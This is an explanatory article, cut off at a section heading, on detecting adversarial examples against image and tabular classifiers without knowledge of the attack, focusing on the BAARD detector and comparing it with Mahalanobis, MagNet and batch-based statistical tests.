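# Detecting adversarial inputs without knowing the attack: checking an input against the training data and the predicted label

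## Adversarial inputs, detectors and an idea borrowed from chemistry

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Such inputs matter wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer. For example, a malware author wants a file to pass as harmless. A few marks on a stop sign may also be enough to make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. Some defences change the classifier so that small alterations no longer fool it. Others leave it unchanged and add a detector, which accepts or rejects each input before anyone uses the label.

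Many detectors are designed around a particular attack. An attack-agnostic detector assumes no particular attack and instead compares the input with the classifier's training data and with the label the classifier predicts for it. Chang, Dost and colleagues introduced one such detector, BAARD ("Blocking Adversarial examples by testing for Applicability, Reliability and Decidability"), in *Intriguing Usage of Applicability Domain* (2021) and rebuilt it in *BAARD* (2023). They took its three stages from chemistry, where people had long needed to know when to distrust a model's prediction about a new compound.

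### Classifiers and how to fool them

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. These values are the input's features. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a neural-network classifier as F(x) = y, where x is the input and y holds one number per class. A final step, the softmax, makes the numbers in y lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so that people treat yᵢ as the probability that x belongs to class i. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. (Nothing in the softmax guarantees that an output of 0.98 is right 98 times in 100.)

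An attacker starts from an input x with correct label C\*(x). In an untargeted attack, they look for a nearby input x′ to which the classifier C assigns any label other than C\*(x). In a targeted attack, they choose a wrong label t beforehand and look for a nearby x′ with C(x′) = t.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a small change can be enough, using about the simplest classifier there is, a weighted sum. Suppose a model separates threes from sevens by multiplying each of the 784 pixels by a weight and adding up the results, and a positive total means "seven". A picture of a three scores −2, which the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns into a 12% probability of a seven. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. (This ignores the limit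 that brightness must stay between 0 and 1.) If the weights have an average size of 0.05, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. The picture now scores 1.92, and the model classifies it as a seven with 87% probability.

In general the shift is εmn, where ε is the change per feature, m the average size of a weight and n the number of features. No single pixel changes by more than ε, but the total shift grows with n. Random noise of the same size causes a much smaller shift, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. On real images of threes and sevens, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of such a model from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

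They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness. The same recipe with the same ε made one network mislabel 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Because the confidence was so high, the obvious safeguard of rejecting inputs when the classifier's own probability is low would have missed most of those errors. The alteration can also be too small to notice, as in the field's best-known picture, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), of an altered panda that a network labels "gibbon".

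### Measuring the change

Researchers measure the attacker's list of changes, δ = x′ − x, with a norm and cap its size with a perturbation budget, also written ε. Two norms are common in work on detectors.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature: max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

The attack on the three above has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If the attacker had instead turned one black pixel white and changed nothing else, both norms would equal 1. The first change is therefore smaller under L∞ but larger under L2, so you can't directly compare an ε of 0.3 in one norm with an ε of 0.3 in the other. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every feature a little, while an L2 limit allows large changes to a few features. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

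### Five attacks

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the classifier's output fits a given label, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each feature raises the loss.

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), with the loss computed for the true label.
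- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) repeats FGSM in smaller steps and, as *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes it, projects the result back inside the budget.
- **APGD** (Auto-PGD) is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself during the run.
- **Carlini-Wagner** (CW) searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong label, after rewriting the pixels through the tanh function to make the search easier.
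- **The decision-tree attack** finds a nearby leaf of the tree with a different label and changes only the features that decide the path to it.

The formula for FGSM in the BAARD papers has a minus sign. This is the targeted version, which steps towards a chosen wrong label by lowering the loss for that label, although the experiments are untargeted.

For a detector, these attacks differ mainly in how far they move the input. FGSM, PGD and APGD use the budget to make the classifier as wrong as possible, and a generous budget can let them move the input far from any real data. CW stops soon after the label flips. The decision-tree attack can make even smaller changes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) introduced it in *Transferability in Machine Learning* and measured its average total change at about 1%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks they ran on other kinds of model. A test for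 extreme values might detect a strong APGD attack but find almost no signal in a CW attack, which is one reason to use more than one test.

### What the attacker knows

A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system. In the BAARD experiments, this attacker has full access to the classifier and its training data but doesn't know that a detector is present. A white-box attacker also knows the detector. A white-box adaptive attack uses this knowledge to beat the classifier and the detector together.

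Papers use "white-box" and "grey-box" differently. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacker has complete access to the neural network, but the same attacker would count as grey-box against a system with a detector the attacker can't see.

Chang and colleagues consider the grey-box case the most likely in practice, because many systems build on well-known pre-trained models but keep their defences secret. Keeping the classifier secret as well may add little protection, as Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 by attacking digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without seeing either model. They sent 800 queries to the classifiers, trained a substitute model on the answers, and crafted adversarial digits against the substitute. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of these digits and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

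The secrecy of the detector is the weaker half of the assumption, because a detector rejects inputs and an attacker who can submit them will sooner or later notice the rejections. A grey-box result therefore describes how a defence performs before attackers adapt to the detector. Chang and colleagues themselves call the white-box setting the standard for comparing defences, because it measures the worst case.

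### Scoring a detector

Most detectors score how suspicious each input is and reject those that score above a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Researchers commonly report TPR at 5% FPR. With 1,000 clean images, this means setting the threshold so that 50 of them score above it, then measuring the share of attacks that also do.

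The AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random clean input. Guessing gives 50%, and an AUC well below 50% means that attacks tend to score as more normal than clean inputs.

A detector with a respectable AUC can still be poor. One that gives half of all attacks an extreme score and cannot tell the other half from clean inputs has an AUC of 75% and catches about 52% of attacks at 5% FPR. A second detector that raises the scores of all attacks a little can also have an AUC of 75%, but if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it catches only about 24% at the same FPR. Even a 5% FPR is high for a system in use. If one input in a thousand is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks at that FPR, fewer than 2 in every 100 inputs it rejects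 are attacks.

Two other measures need careful interpretation. In white-box tests, researchers often report the bypass rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels and the detector misses. The 2021 BAARD paper reports the combined accuracy of the classifier and detector, counting an adversarial example as handled if the detector rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly. An attack too weak to change the classifier's label therefore raises the score, and these figures can't be compared with the AUCs in the 2023 paper.

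### The premise, and the alternative

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a four until the classifier labels it a three. A person still sees a four, and the altered image is within ε of the original. It would look normal among the fours in the training data, but it should look odd among the threes, because its strokes are in the wrong places and the training images closest to it are all fours. Attack-agnostic detectors such as BAARD look for this mismatch between an input and the training examples of its predicted class, which does not depend on how the attacker found the change.

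Chang and colleagues argued in 2021 that, once the label flips, one has to judge the input against the other class's domain, where it will most likely be unusual. They added that otherwise the attack would have no effect. This reasoning seems hasty, because some fours are so sloppily written that they already resemble nines, and a slight change can make such a picture about as typical of the nines as many true nines are.

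A second difficulty is choosing where to measure resemblance. For images, the 2023 version of BAARD compares latent features, the values that a neural network computes at an inner layer, instead of raw pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that two images a person can hardly tell apart may belong to completely different classes in a network's internal representation. In that space, an altered four may be most of the way from the fours to the threes. The premise is therefore plausible, but it is an empirical claim that can hold for one attack and feature space and fail for another.

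The usual alternative is to train a detector on examples of attacks. Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID), a 2018 detector that examines how training points cluster around an input at each layer of a network, learns its statistics from a mixture of clean, noisy and adversarial inputs. Chang and colleagues object that generating the attacks takes computing time and that the resulting detector may fail on other types of attack, such as those under a different norm. Attackers are also not limited to the kinds of attack a defender expects. Chang and colleagues cite a proposal by Gilmer and colleagues, who drew a randomly oriented line across an image. Any human would spot the line, but it fools classifiers and gets past many defences.

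The idea of checking inputs against what is normal predates BAARD. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues concluded that systems should check that inputs belong to the expected distribution. They compared this to the input validation that ordinary software needs because of SQL injection (malicious database commands entered through a web form), but left open how to do it.

A detector is strictly "attack-agnostic" if its designers fit it on clean data only, and BAARD does not quite meet that standard. The 2021 version sets its rejection thresholds using clean data, but its designers used APGD examples to choose the number of neighbours to consult. The 2023 version departs further from the standard because its final step is a logistic regression fitted to tell adversarial from legitimate inputs. The three scores that the regression combines still come from the training data and the classifier alone.

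### The applicability domain

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict what a compound will do from its structure, for example whether it is toxic. Laboratories have tested only a small fraction of the possible compounds, so a model often faces a molecule unlike anything in its training data, and it still makes a prediction. The glossary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines a model's *applicability domain* as the property or structure space in which people consider its predictions reliable.

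In November 2004, the OECD adopted five principles for validating QSAR models, one of which is a defined domain of applicability. The European Union's REACH law on chemicals, in force since 2007, allows predictions to be used where experiments are missing if the model's validity is justified, according to *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*.

By then "applicability domain" covered many different methods. Some checked whether each feature of a compound fell within the range seen in the training data, some measured the distance to the nearest known compounds, and others used the model's confidence. In 2016 Thierry Hanser and colleagues at Lhasa Limited, a charity in Leeds, proposed sorting these methods under three questions, to be asked in order. Hanser's slides on the proposal, *Applicability Domain*, start with a model that is right 83%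 of the time. That average may be enough for someone screening a million compounds, but someone assessing the risk of a single compound can't tell from it whether the prediction for that compound is correct.

**Does the model apply to this compound at all?** The model's designer decides which kinds of compound it covers. A model for small organic molecules, for example, excludes polymers, proteins and inorganic substances. The model also doesn't apply if the compound's measured properties fall outside the range of the training set, or if the compound has a structural feature that no training compound has. Hanser's example of such a feature is a boronic acid group.

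To judge whether a particular prediction is reliable, the user looks at the compound's nearest neighbours, the training compounds most similar to it. The user checks how close they are, whether the laboratory that measured them followed good practice, and how well the model predicted them when its builders held them out for testing. The user then decides how much reliability is enough.

**Is the decision clear?** Even good evidence can conflict. The nearest neighbours may be split between toxic and harmless, or the trees in a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) may disagree. The model should then output "equivocal". Some chemists use a fixed probability range to identify these cases. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, for example, counts any compound with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as out of domain.

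In *Comprehensive Analysis of Applicability Domains of QSPR Models for Chemical Reactions*, Rakhimbekova, Madzhidov and colleagues (2020) interpret the scheme to mean that a prediction should be trusted only if it passes on all three counts. They also point out that a domain must exclude some inputs to offer any protection, but that a model is useless if its domain admits only the training compounds. Designers of detectors face the same trade-off, which they express as the false positive rate.

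Chemists still use the framework, and recent work gives some idea of how useful it is. Jacob, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data*, trained a model on 48 polyesters to predict whether an enzyme would break them down, then made ten new ones to test it. The model was right about four of the seven polyesters inside its domain and none of the three outside. This is a very small sample, and even if the domain made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that all four correct predictions fell inside it. The three polyesters outside the domain closely resembled the training polymers overall. They failed Hanser's first question despite this similarity, so the first two questions do detect different problems.

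The order of the questions has firmer support. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) evaluated methods that attach calibrated uncertainty to a prediction, which belong to the third question. It used compounds that differed from the training data, many of them tested later. In most cases, a simple nearest-neighbour check could separate the compounds whose stated uncertainty was trustworthy from the rest. This suggests that a model's uncertainty estimates are less reliable for inputs unlike its training data.

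### From compounds to classifiers

BAARD applies the three questions to any classifier. After the classifier labels an input, BAARD computes three scores from the input, its label and the training data.

| Question in chemistry | How a compound fails | BAARD's check | Applied to a "4" that the classifier reads as "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | It contains a group absent from the training set | Global check (S1) | Is any feature far outside the range of the training threes? |
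| Reliability | It has no close neighbours among tested compounds | Local check (S2) | How far away are the nearest training threes? |
| Decidability | The evidence conflicts | Output-coherence check (S3) | Does the classifier's output agree with its outputs on the most similar training images, whatever their label? |

In the 2021 version, the checks run in sequence, each with its own threshold, and stop at the first one an input fails. In the 2023 version, all three scores go into the logistic regression, which returns a single decision. The third check also changed, and now uses the classifier's outputs on the neighbours instead of their labels.

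The 2021 paper presents BAARD as a defence for automated services that choose a model for the user. BAARD therefore treats the classifier as a black box and works equally well with decision trees or support vector machines. The 2023 version is less independent of the model when it handles images, because it uses latent features from inside a neural network.

BAARD also makes an important change to the idea from chemistry, since its first two checks compare the input only with training examples of the predicted class. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, distinguish two reasons why a prediction may fail: the compound may lie far from the training data, or close to the boundary between classes. Tests for the first, which they call novelty detection, ignore labels and measure only whether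 the compound resembles something in the training set. An altered four would easily pass such a test, since the training set is full of fours. Without the restriction to the predicted class, BAARD's first two checks could not make use of the premise that an attack flips the label.

The analogy is weakest on intent. Nobody designs a compound to deceive the model that will assess it. New compounds may be unusual, but for reasons unrelated to the test, so the test's measured failure rate on past compounds gives a chemist some basis for expecting a similar rate on later ones. An attacker who knows the test, however, can search for inputs on which it fails.

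In chemistry, Klingspohn and colleagues compared measures of reliability across six kinds of classifier and ten data sets, and the classifier's own estimate of class probability was consistently the best. It is a terrible measure to rely on against an attacker, though, because FGSM and its successors push that probability up.

Some researchers in chemistry now let an algorithm propose new molecules and reward it for those that a classifier rates highly. This comes close to an adversarial attack because it optimises against a model, although nobody means any harm. *PROFIS*, a method of this sort, searches for molecules that maximise the classifier's confidence, so its designers do not rely on confidence to mark the domain. They instead measure each candidate's similarity to its three nearest training compounds. This works as long as the search has no access to the similarity score, but a white-box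 attacker would add that score to the objective.

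## The global check: is the input typical of the predicted class?

BAARD's global check, which Chang and colleagues describe as a sanity check, tests whether any single feature has an unusual value for the predicted class. It needs the least computation of the three checks. Running it first saves computation in the 2021 version, because an input that fails one check skips the rest.

### A box for each class

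In 2021, Chang and colleagues defined a box for each class, using the lowest and highest values of each feature among the class's training examples. An input labelled "3" passed only if every feature fell within the range found in the training 3s.

They list three weaknesses of this method. One odd training example can stretch the box a long way. An input fails the check even if it lies only slightly outside the range, which can produce many false alarms. An untampered image may also fail if it is shifted or rotated. To limit the effect of odd examples, they set the borders at a quantile q of the training values instead of at the extremes. The default, q = 1.0, keeps the full range, and they lowered it to 0.98 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the other two problems, they suggest adding noise to the training data, or flipping, rotating and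 cropping the images, before drawing the box. They advise against adding noise when the features come from precise sensors.

MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per class. If a new value comes from the same continuous distribution as 6,000 old ones, it has a 2 in 6,001 chance of being the new lowest or highest. If the 784 pixels were independent, about 23% of clean inputs would have at least one value outside the class's training range and raise a false alarm. The real rate should be much lower, because neighbouring pixels depend on one another and many central pixels range from 0 to 1 within a class, so no value there can be out of range.

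For the same reason, the box offers no protection at those central pixels. It is strict mainly near the edges, where the training images are always black. An attack that can change every pixel by 0.3 will brighten some of those black pixels, which probably explains why the check alone perfectly separated such attacks from clean digits in the 2021 tests. That result may be due more to MNIST's black margins than to the method.

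### The largest z-score

The 2023 version replaces the box with a score. For every feature, Chang and colleagues compute

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the input's value and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature among training examples of the predicted class. The score S1 is the largest absolute z over all features.

Suppose the classifier labels an input "3", and there are only three features (the numbers are invented):

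| Feature | Mean of training threes | Standard deviation | Input | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| C | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −1.3 |

S1 is 4.5 and comes from feature B. The input is further from the mean on C in raw units, but threes vary a lot on C. If the training fours have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on B, the input's value on B would have a z of only 0.33 among them, so it would be typical of a four even though it is unusual for a three.

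The z-score is also less sensitive to odd training examples than a full-range box. If one sloppy three has a value of 1.8 on B, the box stretches to 1.8 and admits the input. One example among thousands hardly changes the mean or standard deviation, so S1 stays close to 4.5.

On raw pixels, however, the z-score can be very sensitive to noise. If a pixel near the edge is black in all but one of 6,000 training threes, and has brightness 0.5 in that one, its standard deviation is about 0.0065. A faint speck of brightness 0.1 at that spot then has a z-score of about 15. If the pixel is black in every training three, σ is zero and the z-score is undefined. Chang and colleagues say they moved away from raw pixels because of this sensitivity to noise in sparse data and the problem of shifted and rotated images.

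For images, Chang and colleagues therefore use latent features, taken between the network's convolutional layers and its fully connected layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture, so when a digit moves by two pixels, the filters' responses mostly move with it. Many networks then merge neighbouring responses, which absorbs part of the shift. They write that latent features overcome both problems, but this seems too strong for rotation, since ordinary convolutional networks have no built-in tolerance for rotation and must learn it from rotated training images. Tabular data have neither problem, so the check uses the original features.

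### What the maximum costs

A z above 3 sounds alarming. For a single normally distributed feature it is, because only 0.27% of clean values are that far from the mean in either direction. But S1 gives every feature a chance to raise the alarm. A typical ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, has 512 latent features. If these were independent and normal, the share of clean inputs with at least one |z| above 3 would be

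1 − 0.9973⁵¹² ≈ 75%.

A threshold that rejects only 5% of clean inputs would have to be about 3.9, or 2.8 with ten features. These figures assume that the features are independent and normal, which real latent features are not. Correlation tends to make the maximum smaller, while heavy tails make it larger, so the designer has to learn the threshold from clean data instead of calculating it from the normal distribution.

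Taking the maximum also determines which attacks the check can detect. The table compares the maximum with the sum of all the squared z-scores on 512 independent normal features, with each threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs.

| Attacker's change | Caught by the largest absolute z | Caught by the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| One feature moves by 6 standard deviations | 98% | about 30% |
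| Every feature moves by half a standard deviation | 17% | 97% |

The sum doesn't reveal one extreme feature, because the ordinary variation of the other 511 hides it. The maximum misses a small change to every feature because no single feature stands out, even though that change has almost twice the Euclidean length of the single-feature change (11.3 against 6).

This fits how the check behaves in practice. Under APGD, S1 rises with the budget. Against CW, with its minimal changes, Chang and colleagues found in 2021 that the global check was the weakest of their three. The size of the budget matters as much as the attack. An L∞ budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 features, allows a change of Euclidean length up to 16.6. The global check alone had an AUC of 85% at that budget but only 53%, barely better than guessing, at an L2 budget of 2. (The captions describe both attacks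 as APGD, while the text seems to describe one of them as CW.)

### Adding up the deviations

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use a more refined version of the sum. They model the latent features f(x) of each class c as a Gaussian cloud with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. An input's score is

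M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to the centre of class c. M is therefore the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class, and a very low M is suspicious.

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared z-scores. If they are correlated, the distance can reveal inputs that no feature-by-feature test would detect. For example, if two features each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an input that is 1.5 above the mean on both has a distance of about 1.5. An input that is 1.5 above the mean on the first and 1.5 below on the second has the same S1, 1.5, but its distance is 6.7 because the two features almost never deviate that far in opposite directions.

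All classes share one covariance matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, single classes usually have too few examples to estimate their own. With 512 features the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, has only 500 training images per class. Lee and colleagues also justify the shared matrix theoretically. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give the same formula for class probabilities as a softmax layer, so the latent features of a softmax network might plausibly follow such a model. This does not prove that they do, but classifying images by the nearest Gaussian was about as accurate as using the softmax.

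The full detector computes M at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the results. Lee and colleagues learn the weights by logistic regression on clean and adversarial examples, so the detector is not strictly attack-agnostic. The choice of training attack also affects detection. When they trained the weights on FGSM alone, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 96% to 94% for CW, but from 92% to 78% for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way across the classifier's decision boundary.

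*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) uses the same distances without any attack examples, passing them to two standard anomaly detectors fitted only on clean images. Against CW on CIFAR-10, one detector had an AUC of 84% and the other 59%, so much of the performance depends on the choice of anomaly detector.

### Directions in which clean images hardly vary

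Cheng and colleagues' own method starts from principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of pixels, called directions, and ranks them by how much the training images vary along each one. People usually keep the first few directions, but Cheng and colleagues keep the last 32, along which the images vary least.

Their argument is short. Let λ be the variance of clean images along some direction, and let the attacker add a change of length ‖δ‖. If the change is independent of the image, the variance of altered images along that direction is at most λ + ‖δ‖², so it grows by a factor of at most

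1 + ‖δ‖²/λ.

The paper's text omits the square, but its equations require it. With a change of length 0.5, a direction with variance 25 gains at most 1%, while one with variance 0.01 can gain a factor of 26. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the low-variance directions tend to be fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. An attack can leave a strong trace in these directions even if the picture looks unchanged.

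The formula gives only an upper limit, which an attack reaches if its whole change lies along that one direction. Cheng and colleagues found that FGSM came much closer to the limit than random noise did. When they kept the 32 directions with the highest variance instead, detection was no better than guessing.

Cheng and colleagues also measure how sharply the loss curves around the input, because they hypothesize that attacks produce inputs where the curvature is unusual. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full matrix of second derivatives has over nine million entries. They reduce it to one number by adding up the absolute values, and repeat this at the network's inner layers to get 13 numbers in total. A standard approximation makes the computation practical and doesn't need the true label. Averaged over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 88.5% with the low-variance directions alone, 86% with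 curvature alone and 94.9% with both, so the two capture different information. The detector is fitted only to clean images, but the reported results are the best from a search over its settings, so they are probably somewhat too high.

### Rebuilding the input

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, measure typicality without any explicit statistics. They train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code, on clean images only. It should reproduce a clean image well and an unusual one badly, so the detector rejects an input if the reconstruction error

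E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

is too large, where ae(x) is the reproduction. They choose the threshold on clean images to meet a false positive rate set in advance, so this detector is attack-agnostic in the strict sense.

Choosing a p-norm is like choosing between the maximum and the sum. Meng and Chen note that a large p makes the error sensitive to the single worst pixel, while a small p makes it reflect all pixels more evenly. They chose two detectors, with p = 1 and p = 2.

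Like BAARD's global check, reconstruction error has trouble detecting small changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, even says that it works only for large ones. MagNet therefore has two more parts. One compares the classifier's output on the input with its output on the reproduction, since a small difference in pixels can still change the label. This comparison fails if the classifier is extremely confident about both. For example, if one class leads by 10 before the softmax on the input and by 5 on the reproduction, a two-class softmax turns these leads into nearly equal probabilities, 99.995% and 99.3%. Meng and Chen therefore divide the values by a constant before the softmax. Dividing these leads by 10 gives 73% and 62%.

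The last part, the reformer, passes whatever the detectors accept through an autoencoder, and MagNet classifies the reproduction instead of the original. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), the detectors reject inputs with large changes and the reformer is supposed to repair small ones. Some attacks evade both. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against attacks that minimise the sum of the absolute changes, even if the attacker doesn't know MagNet is there.

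### Judging a batch

A shift too small to detect in one input may be obvious across fifty. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest difference between the two sets in the average value of any function from a given family. They resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the MMD gets by chance.

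Fifty adversarial inputs were usually enough to detect an attack reliably, and ten were enough to detect an attack on support vector machines. The test failed to detect the decision-tree attack on MNIST, even with 500 inputs. That attack changed one pixel on average, and the MMD between the altered digits and the training data was 0.10, about the same as for unaltered digits. The MMD for FGSM with a budget of 0.275 was 0.60.

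Grosse and colleagues also ran the test class by class, which is directly relevant to BAARD's premise. They write that comparing adversarial inputs with the wrongly predicted class generally worked better than comparing them with the original class. In their table, however, comparing with the predicted class never works better and sometimes works much worse. The column headings may be swapped, since the text describes a total failure on MNIST decision trees that the table lists under the opposite heading. As published, the experiment doesn't establish which comparison works better.

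A batch test can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which input to reject. To judge single inputs, Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier to put adversarial examples in a separate class, so their method was no longer attack-agnostic. In *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019) instead shrank the batch by replacing raw pixels with the network's output probabilities, ten numbers per image, and comparing these with the outputs for clean images of the predicted class. For a single input, one of their measures is, up to a constant, the average distance between that input's output and the clean outputs. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, that measure had an AUC of 76% with a single input and 87% with a batch of twenty.

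*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) builds a batch from one image by making many copies with random noise. Before deployment, the method repeatedly draws two sets of clean images from a class, compares their latent features, and records how well they match as a p-value. The histogram of these p-values is the class's "identity". When an input arrives, the method measures how far its noisy copies are from each class's identity, once with the original network and once with a twin retrained on compressed (JPEG2000) images. It rejects the input if the two lists of distances differ too much. Compression removes part of an attacker's change, so the lists should differ substantially only if the image was attacked. On CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM, the original network classified 63% correctly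 and the twin 82%.

They report catching between 97% and 100% of attacks on three data sets. But they chose the threshold so that every clean test image would pass, while also aiming for good results on the adversarial images. This guarantees that there are no false alarms on those clean images, so an independent set of clean images would be a better test. They did not try an attack designed to beat the detector.

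The most recent batch test is *USAD*, by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026). They argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average of the features, while adversarial examples often differ in other ways. USAD measures two of these by comparing the spread of the batch's latent features with that of a clean reference set, and by adding random noise to each input and comparing how the features respond. To set the threshold, Zhou and colleagues pool the batch with the reference set, reshuffle them many times and recompute the statistic each time. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% per batch if the clean inputs come from the reference distribution.

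USAD detected essentially all batches of ten PGD images at an L∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 75% for the best MMD-based competitor. Detection is harder in real traffic because most inputs are clean. When only ten inputs in a batch of fifty were adversarial, USAD detected 35% of batches, while its measure of spread alone detected 78%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the data may trigger the test if it affects the same statistics.

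### What "typical" refers to

These tests need different things from the defender, and they also disagree about what an input should be typical of.

| Test | Compares the input with | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| BAARD's global check | The predicted class | One input |
| Lee and colleagues | The nearest class | One input, several inner layers, attack examples |
| Cheng and colleagues | All clean data | One input, second derivatives of the loss |
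| MagNet | All clean data | One input, trained autoencoders |
| Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas | Every class in turn | One input, many noisy copies, a second network |
| Grosse and colleagues | All training data or one class | Usually 10 to 100 inputs |
| USAD | A clean reference set | About 10 inputs, more if most are clean |

Mahalanobis detection compares the input with the nearest class, without using the predicted label. Near the end of the network this makes little difference, because the nearest class is usually the predicted one. At an early layer, a four altered so that the classifier labels it a three may still be closest to the fours, and the detector then measures how typical it is of fours. BAARD would measure how typical it is of threes, which should be a harder test for the altered image to pass.

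Cheng and colleagues' low-variance directions and MagNet's reconstruction error also ignore the label, and an altered four does resemble the training fours. When these methods succeed, the alteration must have left traces not found in clean images of any class. Unlike BAARD's check, they can therefore work even if the input fits its new class well, but they fail if the attacker makes a change that looks natural.

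BAARD's global check and the Mahalanobis detector can also both miss atypical inputs, because they describe a class by a single centre. Suppose half of all sevens have a crossbar and half don't, and a feature that responds to the bar is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second. The mean and standard deviation are both 2. An input with a value of 2 has a z of zero and would also fall well inside the 2021 box, although no training seven has that value.

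## The local check: is the input close to training examples of its predicted class?

BAARD's local check can detect inputs that the global check misses, such as the seven with half a crossbar. It measures how far the input as a whole is from the closest training examples of the predicted class.

### Computing the score

In the 2023 version, Chang and colleagues compute the score S2 as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of m training examples that carry the predicted label.
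2. Compute the angular distance between the input and each of them, D(a, b) = arccos(S) / π. Here S is the cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Average the k smallest distances.

For images, a and b are latent features, k is 5 and m is 1,000. S2 lies between 0 and 1, because the arccosine lies between 0 and π and is then divided by π. If no latent feature is negative, which is common because many networks set negative values to zero, S2 can't exceed 0.5. S1 has no upper limit and often exceeds 3 on clean inputs, so anyone who combines the two scores has to rescale them. The algorithm's listing wrongly gives the range of S2 as 0 to 2π, and Chang and colleagues use that range to argue that the two scores have similar scales.

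Suppose a network computes only two latent features, A and B, and labels an image "3" whenever A is larger than B (the numbers are invented). An image of a four has the features (5, 6). An attacker alters it until they are (6, 5), and the label changes to "3". The sample contains five training threes:

| Training three | Cosine similarity to the input | Angle | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | 0.944 | 19.3° | 0.107 |
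| (9, 3) | 0.931 | 21.4° | 0.119 |
| (7, 2) | 0.915 | 23.9° | 0.133 |
| (8, 2) | 0.901 | 25.8° | 0.143 |
| (6, 1) | 0.863 | 30.3° | 0.169 |

With k = 3, S2 is the average of the first three distances, which is 0.12. A genuine 3 with features (7, 3) would score only 0.03.

The angle doesn't depend on the overall size of the features. An input at (12, 10) would also score 0.12, although it is twice as far from the origin. If an attack scales up every feature by the same factor, the local check can't detect the change, and BAARD has to rely on the global check.

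### Why the search stays within the predicted class

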